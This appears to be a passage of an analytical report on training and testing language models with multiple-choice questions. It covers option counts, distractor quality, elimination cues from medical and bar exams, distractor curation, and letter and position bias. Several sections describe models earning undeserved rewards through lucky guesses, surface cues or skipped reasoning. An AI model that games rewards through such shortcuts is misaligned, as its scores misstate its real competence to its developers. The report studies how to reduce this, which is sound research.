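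The table gives accuracy in per cent, with Llama's score first and Qwen's second.

| Options in training | 2-option test | 4-option test | 6-option test | 8-option test | 10-option test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.27 / 77.61 | 67.82 / 64.19 | 60.50 / 56.34 | 54.28 / 49.50 | 52.44 / 46.66 | 63.06 / 58.86 |
| 4 | 79.95 / 72.15 | 69.96 / 65.15 | 63.79 / 58.22 | 57.40 / 51.92 | 56.19 / 48.57 | 65.46 / 59.20 |
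| 6 | 79.57 / 71.17 | 69.58 / 64.36 | 64.07 / 57.49 | 59.21 / 52.71 | 57.87 / 49.68 | 66.06 / 59.08 |
| 8 | 76.76 / 67.68 | 69.65 / 61.59 | 63.93 / 56.34 | 60.92 / 52.13 | 58.17 / 48.37 | 65.89 / 57.22 |
| 10 | 76.98 / 68.68 | 69.79 / 63.67 | 63.32 / 57.82 | 60.19 / 53.50 | 58.61 / 50.07 | 65.78 / 58.75 |

Training with more options looks clearly better on the ten-option test. Llama scores 52.44 per cent after training with two options, 56.19 with four and 58.61 with ten, and Qwen scores 46.66, 48.57 and 50.07. Random guessing can't explain these differences, because every model takes the same ten-option test.

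On the two-option test, however, two-option training beats ten-option training by 3.3 points for Llama and 8.9 for Qwen. Averaged over all five tests, Llama does best after six-option training and Qwen after four-option training. Qwen's average is slightly higher after two-option training than after ten-option training.

Small differences in the table may be noise. With 1,413 questions, a score near 58 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the table doesn't report variation across repeated runs. Llama's six-point gain from two options to ten is too large to dismiss as noise, but its scores on the ten-option test after training with six, eight and ten options (57.87, 58.17 and 58.61) are too close to rank.

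### The mismatch effect

To summarize the table, Guo and colleagues define the option-count gap as Δ = *m* − *n*, where *m* is the number of options in training and *n* the number in the test. Tests with more options are harder, so they also normalize each score against the other scores on the same test:

$$z_{m,n} = \frac{A_{m,n} - \mu_n}{\sigma_n}$$

Here *A* is the accuracy of a model trained with *m* options and tested with *n*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the five accuracies on that test. On the ten-option test, Llama's mean is 56.66 and its standard deviation is 2.26, so its normalized score is −1.86 after two-option training and +0.86 after ten-option training.

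Averaging the normalized scores at each gap, as calculated from the table above, gives:

| Δ | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 | +6 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −1.86 | −0.97 | −0.62 | −0.12 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.36 | −0.37 | −1.14 |
| Qwen | −1.68 | −0.95 | −0.12 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.16 | −0.39 | −0.59 | −0.80 |

Both models perform best when the test questions have as many options as the training questions, and they get worse as the test questions have increasingly more or fewer. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to the number of options it sees in training. One sign is that both models choose A and B too often on ten-option questions after training on two-option ones.

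They also report that having too few options in training generally does more harm than having too many. This holds for Llama at every gap, but for Qwen only at gaps of six and eight. At gaps of two and four, Qwen does better with too few.

Much of Llama's asymmetry comes from the two-option training run, which supplies all of the −8 column and part of the other negative columns. Without that run, Llama's averages at −2, −4 and −6 rise to 0.50, 0.06 and −0.21, much closer to those on the positive side. Two-option training may simply prepare a model poorly for tests with more than two options. The normalization also gives small differences a lot of weight. Llama's scores on the four-option test span only about two points, but they count as much as its ten-option scores, which span six.

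Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on the two-option and ten-option versions to see whether a larger model would avoid the problem. Two-option training raised its score on the two-option test from 81.88 to 86.13 per cent but barely changed its score on the ten-option test (62.63 to 62.92). Ten-option training raised the ten-option score to 67.94 and the two-option score to 83.79. The mismatch effect therefore persists in this model, but only ten-option training helped on both tests.

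Guo and colleagues conclude that the effect is a fundamental property of language models. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one model with 14 billion parameters. The model also belongs to the Qwen2.5 family, which they avoided in the main experiment because they feared its training data contained test questions.

A developer who doesn't know the test's format can mix option counts in training. Guo and colleagues tried this by giving each training question two, four, six, eight or ten options with equal probability. Averaged over the five tests, Llama scored 66.02 per cent, almost the same as its best result with a single option count (66.06). Qwen scored 58.76 per cent, a little below its best (59.20).

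### Writing the missing options

A developer can remove options from training questions at random, but adding options means someone has to write them. In a further experiment, Guo and colleagues had a language model add distractors to the two-option and four-option training sets until every question had ten options. They prompted the model for options that were plausible and similar in style to the existing ones, but clearly incorrect.

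Three models wrote distractors: the model about to be trained, Qwen2.5-32B and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. When questions started with two options, adding distractors the model had written itself raised Llama's score on the ten-option test from 52.44 to 56.12 per cent and Qwen's from 46.66 to 50.71. When questions started with four, Llama's score rose only from 56.19 to 56.72, and Qwen's from 48.57 to 50.60. Using distractors from the two stronger models instead changed the final scores by no more than 0.4 points in every case.

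Guo and colleagues infer that the gain comes mainly from matching the format of the test. If it came from knowledge in the new distractors, a stronger model should have written better training questions. Practice with ten options only requires distractors that fill the list, and a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters can write those for itself. This explanation is reasonable, but the test set is too small to rule out a modest advantage for distractors written by stronger models. Expansion also lowers the chance level in training from 50 or 25 per cent to 10, so this experiment alone can't separate the benefit of a familiar format from that of fewer lucky guesses. The cross-evaluation is stronger evidence for the format explanation, because two-option training did best on the two-option test despite having the most lucky guesses.

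Llama's best score with added distractors is about two points below the 58.61 per cent it reached with the original ten options. Qwen's scores with added distractors are slightly above the 50.07 per cent it reached with the original options. Guo and colleagues take Llama's lower score as a sign that the quality of the distractors matters as well as their number.

### Fewer spurious rewards

Adding options reduced spurious rewards. Guo and colleagues collected responses from Llama and Qwen to MMLU-Pro questions with two and with ten options. DeepSeek-V3.1 labeled each answer and its reasoning as correct or incorrect, and people then checked the labels. Across 400 annotated pairs of responses, the rate of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from 0.241 with two options to 0.095 with ten.

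The rate fell to about two fifths of its starting value. It would have fallen to a fifth, or about 0.05, if flawed reasoning had been equally common in both versions and had always ended in a blind guess. So either flawed reasoning was more common with ten options, or some of it led to the correct answer by a method that still worked with extra distractors, such as elimination.

Correct answers are also rarer with ten options, so the spurious share of rewards falls less steeply than the rate. When training and test questions had the same number of options, the two models averaged about 79 per cent accuracy with two options and 54 per cent with ten. At those accuracies, the spurious share of rewards would fall from about 31 to 18 per cent.

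Even with a reduction of that size, Qwen's average over the five tests was no higher after ten-option training than after two-option training. This result fits the theory that luck unrelated to the reasoning mostly slows learning, and it also means that a lower spurious-reward rate doesn't guarantee a better model.

### Up to 32 choices on law exams

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used questions with up to 32 choices, drawn from exams at the University of Zurich's law faculty. It tested existing models and trained none. Each multiple-choice question has a stem followed by several legal statements, and each option is a combination of them, such as the first and the third. Five statements allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, including the one with no statements.

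Fan and colleagues took 385 questions with five statements each and offered the correct combination of statements with 3, 7 or 15 randomly drawn wrong combinations, or with all 31. The stem and the order of the statements stayed the same. The last two columns of the table show results after the standard correction for chance.

| Model | 4 choices (%) | 8 choices (%) | 16 choices (%) | 32 choices (%) | 4, corrected (%) | 32, corrected (%) |
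|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 51.6 | 45.2 | 35.6 | 58 | 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9 | 48.6 | 40.4 | 33.0 | 48 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6 | 36.1 | 28.9 | 16.0 | 45 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0 | 42.3 | 33.2 | 26.3 | 44 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.5 | 44.1 | 36.9 | 24.9 | 43 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 36.4 | 22.6 | 21.8 | 38 | 19 |
| o3-mini | 50.0 | 33.5 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 33 | 14 |
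| Blind guessing | 25.0 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |

These models are from 2024 and 2025. On a broader set of *LEXam* questions with 16 choices, the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet both score just over 52 per cent.

### What a falling score shows

Adding choices lowers the chance level, so scores on the law questions would fall even if the extra choices exposed no gaps in the models' knowledge of law. The correction assumes that a model solves some questions and guesses blindly on the rest. If that were true, its corrected score would stay the same however many choices it saw. But the corrected scores fall by 17 to 31 points between 4 and 32 choices, so some of the success with four choices must have come from something between solving and blind guessing.

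Partial knowledge is a likely explanation. Suppose a model can judge three of the five statements with certainty and knows nothing about the other two. It rules out every combination that conflicts with what it knows and picks at random from the rest. With all 32 combinations on offer, four remain, so it is right 25 per cent of the time. With four choices, made up of the right combination and three randomly drawn wrong ones, it can usually rule out all the wrong ones and is right about 86 per cent of the time. With 8 and 16 choices, the figures are about 70 and 47 per cent. The model knows the same amount of law in every case and never fully solves a question.

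When all 32 combinations are available, a model can choose with confidence only if it can judge all five statements, so a low score doesn't mean it knows little law. A model that judged each statement independently with 81 per cent accuracy would get all five right about 35 per cent of the time, close to Gemini's score.

Gemini's scores also fell further in subjects where it was already weaker. Its public law score dropped from 55.2 per cent with four choices to 12.4 with 32, while its score on English-language questions dropped only from 75.2 to 49.6. Partial knowledge would produce this pattern, although longer lists of similar combinations may also be harder to read and compare. Fan and colleagues attribute the declines to reliance on misleading cues and guessing, and warn that standard multiple-choice tests can make models look better than they are. The number of choices can also change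 which model scores higher. DeepSeek-V3 scored one point above DeepSeek-R1 with four choices and nine points below it with 32.

Chance accounts for much more of the fall in Guo and colleagues' experiment than in *LEXam*. When training and test match, Llama's score drops from 80.27 per cent with two options to 58.61 with ten, a fall of almost 22 points, but its chance-corrected score drops only from 61 to 54. Qwen's raw score falls by 27.5 points and its corrected score by about 11. The two experiments differ in subject, models and training, and also in how their distractors are related. In *LEXam*, knowing whether one statement is true rules out half of the combinations, while a fact that excludes one MMLU-Pro distractor may not help exclude the others.

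## How weak distractors let a model eliminate its way to the answer

Adding options does little to prevent lucky guesses if the new ones are easy to rule out. A model that can rule out eight of the nine distractors in a ten-option question has a 50% chance of guessing the answer. It can do this using subject knowledge, such as pharmacology, or cues in the wording, such as grammar.

### Reasons to reject an option

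A model that rejects ciprofloxacin and doxycycline in the pregnancy question has to connect medical knowledge to a fact in the stem. If the patient weren't pregnant, its reason for rejecting them would not hold.

Rejecting ceftriaxone takes less knowledge, because an injection seems excessive for a woman with one day of mild symptoms. A model can argue this from a general sense of what doctors do, without knowing which bacteria ceftriaxone kills. *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* describes how a student who knows nothing about a topic can likewise discard implausible options and guess among the rest. Students in that study scored higher on average on questions with implausible distractors, although the flaw had no measurable effect on the questions' difficulty or on how well they separated strong students from weak ones.

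A model can also look for clues in how the options are written. The pregnancy question offers few, since five of its options are plain drug names in alphabetical order. Less careful questions offer more, and examiners have catalogued them. The National Board of Medical Examiners, which develops tests for the United States medical licensing examination, publishes a guide for question writers. In it, NBME (2021) warns of flaws that help "testwise" candidates, who are good at taking tests whatever the subject:

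- **Grammar.** A stem ends in "an", and only one of the five options, "asthma attack", begins with a vowel.
- **Length.** The correct definition of a term is longer than the others and is the only one with two parts. Teachers tend to add caveats to the right answer and take less care over the wrong ones.
- **Repeated words.** A patient experiences the world as "unreal", and the key is "derealization".
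- **Exhaustive subsets.** Three of five options state that a drug raises, lowers or doesn't change the potassium in urine. One of them must be right, so a guesser can ignore the other two and has a chance of 33 per cent instead of 20.
- **Absolute terms.** Options containing "never" are less likely to be true than hedged ones.

A subtler flaw is convergence, in which the key has more in common with the other options than any distractor does. In NBME's example, a candidate must choose the form in which local anaesthetics work best: anionic inside the nerve membrane, cationic inside, cationic outside, uncharged inside or uncharged outside. "Anionic" appears only once, and "inside" appears more often than "outside", which leaves cationic inside and uncharged inside. Three of the five options involve a charge, so the candidate picks cationic inside and is right without knowing any pharmacology.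 This happens when a writer starts with the key and makes distractors by varying it.

The *Guidelines Checklist Handout* (2022) from NCCPA, which certifies physician assistants in the United States, covers many of the same clues and also lists unequal intervals between numeric options.

Poorly written questions aren't always easier to answer. *BenchMarker* checks questions against 19 writing rules. Across 12 test sets, ten models averaged 75 per cent accuracy on questions that broke two or more rules and 83 per cent on the rest. Many of the rules concern clarity, and an unclear question is harder even for someone who knows the subject.

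### When elimination is expertise

Physicians also use elimination in differential diagnosis, where they list the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms and test each one against the findings. One of NBME's sample questions works this way. It describes a 32-year-old man who had a respiratory infection ten days ago and has grown weaker over four days. The weakness is symmetric and affects his face, arms and legs. He has no tendon reflexes, but his sensation is normal. The options are acute disseminated encephalomyelitis, Guillain-Barré syndrome, myasthenia gravis, poliomyelitis and polymyositis.

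The missing reflexes make myasthenia gravis and polymyositis less likely, because both usually leave reflexes intact. Poliomyelitis tends to weaken one side more than the other, and acute disseminated encephalomyelitis usually causes confusion or drowsiness. That leaves Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, often after an infection. It also explains everything in the stem.

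Each of these rejections uses a finding from the stem, and the last step checks the remaining diagnosis against the case. A model that skips this check relies on the examiners' guarantee that one of the listed diagnoses is right. Elimination alone is therefore a valid way to answer an exam question, unless "none of the above" is an option. It is risky when a physician is diagnosing a patient, because the true diagnosis may not be on the list.

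Under the "cover-the-options" rule in NBME's guide, someone who knows the subject should usually be able to answer from the stem alone, without eliminating options. NBME also tells question writers to make distractors plausible enough to entice candidates who don't know the answer, because those candidates could otherwise find it by discarding the improbable options.

Legal educators are more positive about elimination. CALI, which publishes lessons for law students, tells candidates that elimination is "critical to success" on the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam, because the examiners want the best of the available answers rather than the best possible answer.

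Hill (2015), in *MBE Test Development*, gives sample questions from that examination, and one of them shows how a good distractor limits elimination. A woman from State A sues a retailer in a state court in State B for $100,000. The retailer has its headquarters in State B and is incorporated in State C. Twenty days after receiving the papers, it moves the case to federal court. Was the move proper? The options are:

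- (A) No, because the retailer acted too late.
- (B) No, because the retailer is based in State B.
- (C) Yes, because the two sides come from different states and the claim exceeds $75,000.
- (D) Yes, because the retailer counts as a citizen of two states, B and C.

A candidate who knows that the deadline is 30 days can reject A, and can reject D because it gives no reason for a federal court to hear the case. B and C both state true facts, so elimination raises the chance of a correct guess to one in two at most. To choose B without guessing, the candidate must know the rule being tested, which is that a defendant sued in its home state can't move a case to federal court on the ground that the parties come from different states.

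Even these questions contain some clues. In a sample question on free speech, the key has 32 words and the next-longest option has 23. But always choosing the longest option would work poorly, since the key is clearly the longest in only two of Hill's seven samples.

### How common weak distractors are

Professional examiners work hard to find weak questions before using them to score candidates. Hill describes how committees of law professors, lawyers and judges draft and revise each bar question, and outside experts then review it. The examiners next include it as an unscored question in a real exam. They keep it only if it is neither too easy nor too hard and if candidates who get it right also tend to score well overall.

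Weak distractors are common where writers have fewer resources. *Nonfunctional distractor analysis* examined 181 questions and found that 205 of their 649 distractors (31.6 per cent) were nonfunctional, meaning that few or no students chose them. In a fifth of the questions, at least three distractors were nonfunctional. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* reports that 71.2 per cent of the questions it covers violated standard guidelines. Implausible distractors and correct answers that were longer than the other options were among the most common flaws. *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties* examined Spain's national entrance exam from 2009 to 2013 and found that even there, about 20 per cent of questions in the last years of that period had flaws that help testwise candidates.

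Some education researchers recommend fewer answer options. *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* cites earlier work concluding that three options are usually enough, because question writers seldom manage to produce three plausible distractors.

MMLU-Pro's developers had language models write additional distractors for MMLU questions. *BenchMarker*'s automated judges flagged implausible distractors in 7 per cent of MMLU questions and 17 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions, and a second correct answer in 10 and 22 per cent respectively. In one question, about the change in an element's atomic number, the key is "zero" and a distractor is "does not change". The judges agree only moderately with human reviewers about writing flaws, so these percentages are approximate.

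### Measuring distractor strength

Guo and colleagues needed to measure how tempting a distractor is to a model. They have the model answer a question *K* times and calculate each distractor's share of the wrong answers:

$$\hat{s}_j = \frac{\text{number of answers that chose distractor } j}{\text{number of answers that were wrong}}$$

If the model is never wrong, every distractor has a strength of zero. Suppose a model answers the pregnancy question eight times and chooses nitrofurantoin four times, ampicillin three times and ceftriaxone once. Ampicillin then has a strength of 0.75, ceftriaxone 0.25 and the other distractors zero.

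The measure depends on how errors are distributed, not on how many there are. If the model had been wrong only once in eight attempts, the distractor it chose that time would have a strength of 1. A distractor can therefore have a high strength even if it rarely misleads the model.

Examiners collect similar figures from people. In one of NBME's examples, 74 per cent of candidates choose the key and the five distractors attract 12, 7, 6, 1 and 0 per cent. Their strengths would be 0.46, 0.27, 0.23, 0.04 and 0, and NBME suggests rewriting the last two. In another example, 43 per cent choose a particular distractor and only 31 per cent choose the key. That distractor would have a strength of 0.62, but NBME considers this pattern a classic sign that a question has two correct answers. The formula can therefore give a high strength to either an effective distractor or a correct answer that the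 examiners failed to mark.

### One weak distractor or one strong one

To test whether a distractor's strength matters in training, Guo and colleagues reused their 8,004 MMLU-Pro training questions but kept only the correct option and one of the nine distractors in each. They chose the distractor either at random or by its strength, which they estimated from eight answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the ten-option test, and its last row repeats the earlier result for ten-option training.

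| Distractor kept in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest for the model itself | 49.36 | 39.87 |
| Chosen at random | 52.44 | 46.66 |
| Strongest for the other small model | 52.25 | 46.94 |
| Strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.13 | 46.41 |
| Strongest for the model itself | 53.22 | 46.98 |
| All nine | 58.61 | 50.07 |

Using the weakest distractor instead of a random one lowers Llama's score by 3.1 points and Qwen's by 6.8. Using the strongest instead of a random one raises their scores by only 0.8 and 0.3 points, less than the standard error of about 1.3 points on a test of this size.

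Guo and colleagues provide good evidence that developers should avoid distractors that the model never chooses. They provide only thin evidence for their broader conclusion that distractors work best when they are selected using the model's own errors. Qwen's own strongest distractors beat the ones chosen using Llama by 0.04 points, which is less than one question on the test. Guo and colleagues also claim that strong distractors make two-option training effective, but random ones were nearly as effective.

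GRPO's use of group averages may explain much of the damage. Eight trial answers can cover at most eight of the nine distractors, so the weakest distractor is always one the model never chose. When it is the only wrong option, the model may be right almost every time. If all eight rollouts are right, their scores all equal the group average, so the model learns nothing from the question. This happens in about 10 per cent of groups at a pass rate of 75 per cent, and in 66 per cent at a pass rate of 95 per cent.

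The training records fit this explanation. The proportion of questions the model got right in every attempt rose quickly with the weakest distractors, but stayed lower with the strongest distractors and with ten options. Responses were also shorter with the weakest distractors. Guo and colleagues suggest the model was skipping detailed reasoning, though easier questions may need less of it. Weak distractors could be harming training by rewarding shortcuts or by leaving too few questions to learn from, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

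The strongest distractors may add so little partly because some of them are correct answers. If 22 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions have one unmarked correct answer among their nine distractors, in line with *BenchMarker*'s estimate, a random draw would include it in about 2 per cent of the two-option questions. Choosing the strongest distractor could include it in up to 22 per cent, since a model that knows the subject will often pick it. Training would then penalize correct answers. This could also explain why the distractors DeepSeek-V3.1 chose did slightly worse than random ones, as a more capable model's "errors" are more likely to be defensible. However, the differences are small enough to be noise, and nobody has checked the selected distractors.

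### Iterative Distractor Curation

Guo and colleagues' remedy for weak distractors is a procedure called Iterative Distractor Curation. It keeps the stem and the key and replaces distractors that don't tempt the model. They applied it to the four-option version of MedQA, where each question has three distractors:

1. **Test the originals.** The model that will later undergo training answers the question several times, giving only a letter. Each distractor that it chooses at least once counts as effective and stays.
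2. **Fill.** If fewer than three distractors are effective, a second model, Qwen2.5-32B, writes new ones for the empty places. The first model answers the revised question, and any new distractor that it chooses stays.
3. **Replace.** Once all three distractors are effective, Qwen2.5-32B writes a replacement for the weakest. The replacement stays only if it has a higher strength than the distractor it replaced.
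4. **Check for equivalence.** A language model compares new distractors with the key and rejects any that mean the same thing.
5. **Select.** After seven rounds of filling or replacing, the procedure picks the version of the question with the most effective distractors. If several versions tie, it picks the one with the lowest pass rate. Original distractors fill any places that are still empty.

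The seven rounds take about an hour and a half on eight H200 processors, and the training that follows takes 18 to 20 hours. Guo and colleagues also tried rewriting all three distractors at once without measuring their strength, but this was less effective.

Their worked example is a question about a man who becomes dizzy five days after treatment for a heart attack. The blood in his pulmonary artery contains more oxygen than expected, which points to a hole between the lower chambers of his heart. The correct answer is a harsh murmur at the lower left edge of the breastbone that lasts throughout each contraction. The untrained model always got the original question right. In the first round, two of three new murmurs drew wrong answers from it. The next successful round supplied a third, and two replacements followed.

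This example is odd in two ways. Qwen2.5-32B attributed the key to a leaking mitral valve, which is the wrong diagnosis, and still wrote distractors that worked. More seriously, the final options are identical to the original ones, on which the model had made no errors. Either Guo and colleagues printed the wrong original question, or the procedure ended with the same options it started with and the strengths it measured were largely sampling noise.

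### Distractors that are also correct

A procedure that favours distractors the model is likely to choose will sometimes produce distractors that are also correct. In a check of 5,000 MedQA training questions over 35,000 rounds, Guo and colleagues found 652 candidate distractors equivalent to the key, affecting 222 questions (4.44 per cent). Many were medical synonyms, such as thiamine for vitamin B1. The equivalence check caught these, and the procedure replaced them.

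The check may miss a larger problem, which is new distractors that are also defensible answers. The model is told to reject a distractor only if it is completely identical in meaning to the key. For the pregnancy question, cephalexin would be a plausible new distractor. Physicians also prescribe this antibiotic for bladder infections in pregnancy, so a candidate could defend it as an answer, but it would pass the check because "cephalexin" doesn't mean "nitrofurantoin". A well-informed model might choose it often, which would give it a high strength and make it more likely to be kept. The 4.44 per cent figure therefore counts only synonyms, and the share of questions that gained a second defensible answer is unknown.

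Machine-written distractors can also introduce new clues. *BenchMarker* reports that when three language models were asked to repair the writing flaws in questions from another test set, TruthfulQA, each added a new flaw to more than half of the questions. Guo and colleagues' prompt asks for distractors that match the key in form and style. This should keep the key from standing out, but modelling distractors on the key can also produce convergence. The strength test might not reveal such a clue, because it measures what tempts the model before training, and the model could learn to use the clue later. Such a shortcut wouldn't necessarily raise scores on tests by other writers, so those scores are a better guide to whether the procedure works.

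### Curated options against open-ended questions

Guo and colleagues compared their procedure with ordinary training on the original MedQA questions and with three ways of making the questions open-ended. Direct conversion removes the options from every question. Filtering discards questions that make no sense without options, such as those containing "which of the following", and removes the options from the rest. Rewriting uses a language model to turn each question into a fill-in-the-blank or short-answer question.

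The table shows accuracy in per cent, with Llama's score first and Qwen's second.

| Test | Untrained | Original options | Direct conversion | Filtering | Rewriting | Curated options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59.07 / 47.21 | 62.14 / 49.25 | 65.20 / 48.70 | 65.04 / 48.00 | 64.41 / 48.39 | 66.14 / 49.80 |
| SuperGPQA, clinical medicine | 33.25 / 25.62 | 33.58 / 25.53 | 35.39 / 26.11 | 35.39 / 26.60 | 35.39 / 26.27 | 35.71 / 27.91 |
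| MMLU-Pro, health | 58.56 / 44.38 | 57.46 / 46.21 | 57.95 / 47.07 | 59.17 / 46.09 | 58.19 / 45.72 | 60.76 / 49.51 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.29 / 10.24 | 16.29 / 10.98 | 15.47 / 10.29 | 16.45 / 10.86 | 15.67 / 10.24 | 19.31 / 11.88 |
| PubMedQA | 78.00 / 69.50 | 77.80 / 72.50 | 78.30 / 72.00 | 78.50 / 72.90 | 78.80 / 71.20 | 77.60 / 74.00 |
| Average | 48.63 / 39.39 | 49.45 / 40.89 | 50.46 / 40.83 | 50.91 / 40.89 | 50.49 / 40.36 | 51.90 / 42.62 |

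Training on curated options gives the highest average for both models. The gains of 3.27 and 3.23 points that Guo and colleagues highlight are relative to the untrained models. The gains over training on the original options are 2.45 points for Llama and 1.73 for Qwen. The gains over filtering, the best conversion for both models, are 0.99 and 1.73 points.

Four of the five tests are multiple choice, which puts the open-ended versions at a disadvantage if a model does best in the format it trained on. The exception is PubMedQA, which Guo and colleagues use as a short-answer test. Llama does worst on it after training on curated options (77.60 per cent) and best after rewriting (78.80). They attribute this to the mismatch in format, but all six of Llama's scores lie within 1.2 points of each other, so the differences may not be meaningful. Qwen does best on PubMedQA after training on curated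 options, which suggests that its gains aren't limited to choosing from a list, but yes/no questions are a weak test of whether a model can produce an answer unaided.

The comparison also lacks a control for difficulty. Curation deliberately lowers the pass rate, so there are fewer questions that the model answers correctly all eight times, which provide no training signal. A developer could get a similar effect by discarding questions that the model always answers correctly. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from blocking elimination and how much from harder questions.

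More direct evidence that curation reduces undeserved rewards comes from Guo and colleagues, who labelled 200 pairs of responses to MedQA questions as they had in their option-count comparison. The rate of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from 0.260 to 0.110, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of the drop may reflect fewer correct answers overall, since the procedure favours options on which the model often fails.

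### Repeated runs, a larger model and law

To check whether the gains were luck, Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, the numbers that control the randomness in training. Curated options averaged 51.83 per cent for Llama and 42.55 for Qwen, with standard deviations of 0.24. The reported averages for ordinary training are 48.59 and 39.33, but these almost exactly match the untrained models' averages in the main comparison (48.63 and 39.39), as do the scores on every individual test, so the baseline is probably mislabelled. The repeated runs show that the results for curated options are stable, but they don't confirm the advantage over ordinary training. If ordinary training varies equally little between runs, gaps of 1.73 and 2.45 points would still be too large for the choice of seed to explain.

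A stronger model doesn't seem to be needed to write the distractors. Llama averaged 52.49 per cent with distractors it wrote itself, slightly above its 51.88 to 51.92 with those written by four larger models. Qwen averaged 42.39 with its own distractors and between 41.51 and 42.62 with those of larger models. The gain from training on curated options was smaller for the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Its average rose by 0.8 to 1.4 points, from 53.91 per cent with the original options to between 54.75 and 55.26.

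Guo and colleagues also tried the procedure on law, using about 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. Over three training runs, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 61.72 per cent to 68.32 with the original options and to 71.05 with curated ones. The test set held only about 100 questions, so the 2.73-point advantage of curated options amounts to about three questions. Repeating the training reduces the effect of a lucky run, but every run used the same test set, and the standard error from the choice of questions is about 4.5 points. The result is encouraging but doesn't establish that the method works for law.

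Guo and colleagues published their paper in July 2026, and no one appears to have independently replicated its results. Every model they trained dates from 2024 and has at most 14 billion parameters. A more capable model would make fewer errors on the original questions, so curation would have more weak distractors to replace. It would also be more likely to choose a new distractor because that distractor is in fact a correct answer.

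## How answer position and letter affect choices and training

Eliminating options depends on their content, but a model can also favour an option because it comes first or is labelled C. This preference is called selection bias. Better distractors don't remove it, because it doesn't depend on what the options say. It matters for training because a model that favours one letter earns extra reward when that letter is correct more often than the others.

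### Separating letters from positions

In an ordinary question, A is always the first option, so a model that often answers A could be following either the letter or the position. Two changes to the question separate these effects. Relabelling changes the letters but keeps every option in its place, so nitrofurantoin stays fifth in the list but becomes option B. A model that follows letters then changes its choice. Reordering with the letters attached moves "E. nitrofurantoin" to the top of the list, which changes the choice of a model that follows positions. Ordinary shuffling moves the drug names but leaves the letters in alphabetical order, so a drug that moves gets both a new letter and a new position. It can therefore reveal selection bias, but not whether the letter or the position causes it.

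Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, named the bias after testing 20 models. Moving every correct answer on MMLU to position A raised Llama-30B's score from 53.1 to 68.2 per cent, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2. The researchers measured the bias by calculating a model's accuracy separately for questions with the correct answer at A, at B and so on, then taking the standard deviation of those accuracies. A standard deviation of zero means the model does equally well wherever the correct answer is.

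GPT-3.5 had a spread of 5.5 points on MMLU. Assigning the letters to the options in random order, which broke the link between letter and position, reduced it to 5.1. Removing the letters and asking for the option's text reduced it to 1.0. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues concluded that letters were the main cause, and that position bias existed but varied irregularly between models.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, looked for the best and worst order of options for each question. GPT-4 scored 66.1 per cent on MMLU's professional law questions in their original order, 53.4 with the worst orders and 78.2 with the best. This range reflects how many questions depend on the order, not how much a random shuffle would lower the score. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that order matters when a model is uncertain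 which of its top two or three options is correct. When they cut each law question to the two options that GPT-4 ranked highest, its score barely changed (65.3 per cent), so the weaker options had made little difference.

*Look at the Text* (2024) points out that much of the early research read a model's choice from the probabilities of its first token instead of from a written answer. Those early figures may not apply to reinforcement learning, which rewards the letter at the end of a written response, usually after some reasoning. However, letting GPT-3.5 reason first only reduced its spread from 5.5 to 4.5.

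### Option order in newer models

In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested how option order affected the scores of models from 2025 on medical questions. They ran most of their multiple-choice tests three times, once in the original order and twice with shuffled options, and compared each model's best and worst scores. Smaller models' scores tended to vary more. Because scores also vary by chance, they reran three leading models on M-ARC, a small medical test, without changing the order. The gap between Grok 4's best and worst scores was 11 points with shuffling and 2 without. The gap fell from 5 points to 3 for GPT-5.1 and from 5 to 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Option order therefore clearly affected Grok 4, but its effect on the other two is hard to distinguish from noise on such a small test.

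Other tests found almost no effect on average scores. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), shuffling changed the average accuracy of two models across six clinical datasets by less than one point. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports no significant position bias in eight models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test.

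However, the average score can stay the same even when many answers change. In the law school test, shuffling changed the result on 25 to 30 per cent of questions for small models, compared with 0.5 to 6.2 per cent for the leading ones. The small models gained about as many right answers as they lost. They were answering unpredictably more than favouring a letter, and a repeat run in the original order might have changed many of the same results.

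It isn't clear whether reasoning reduces position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models depend less on position when finding an answer in one of several documents. But in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), asking four small models to reason before making economic choices strengthened the bias in three and reversed its direction in the fourth. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63.

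### Uneven answer keys

A letter preference only raises a model's average reward if the keys are uneven, and in several medical question sets they are:

| Question set | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, validation | 33.7 | 26.1 | 21.9 | 18.3 |
| PMC-VQA, training | under 14 | 35.6 | 37.8 | under 14 |
| PMC-VQA, test | 21.9 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 15.8 |
| VietMed-MCQ | 22.4 | 50.3 | 20.1 | 7.2 |

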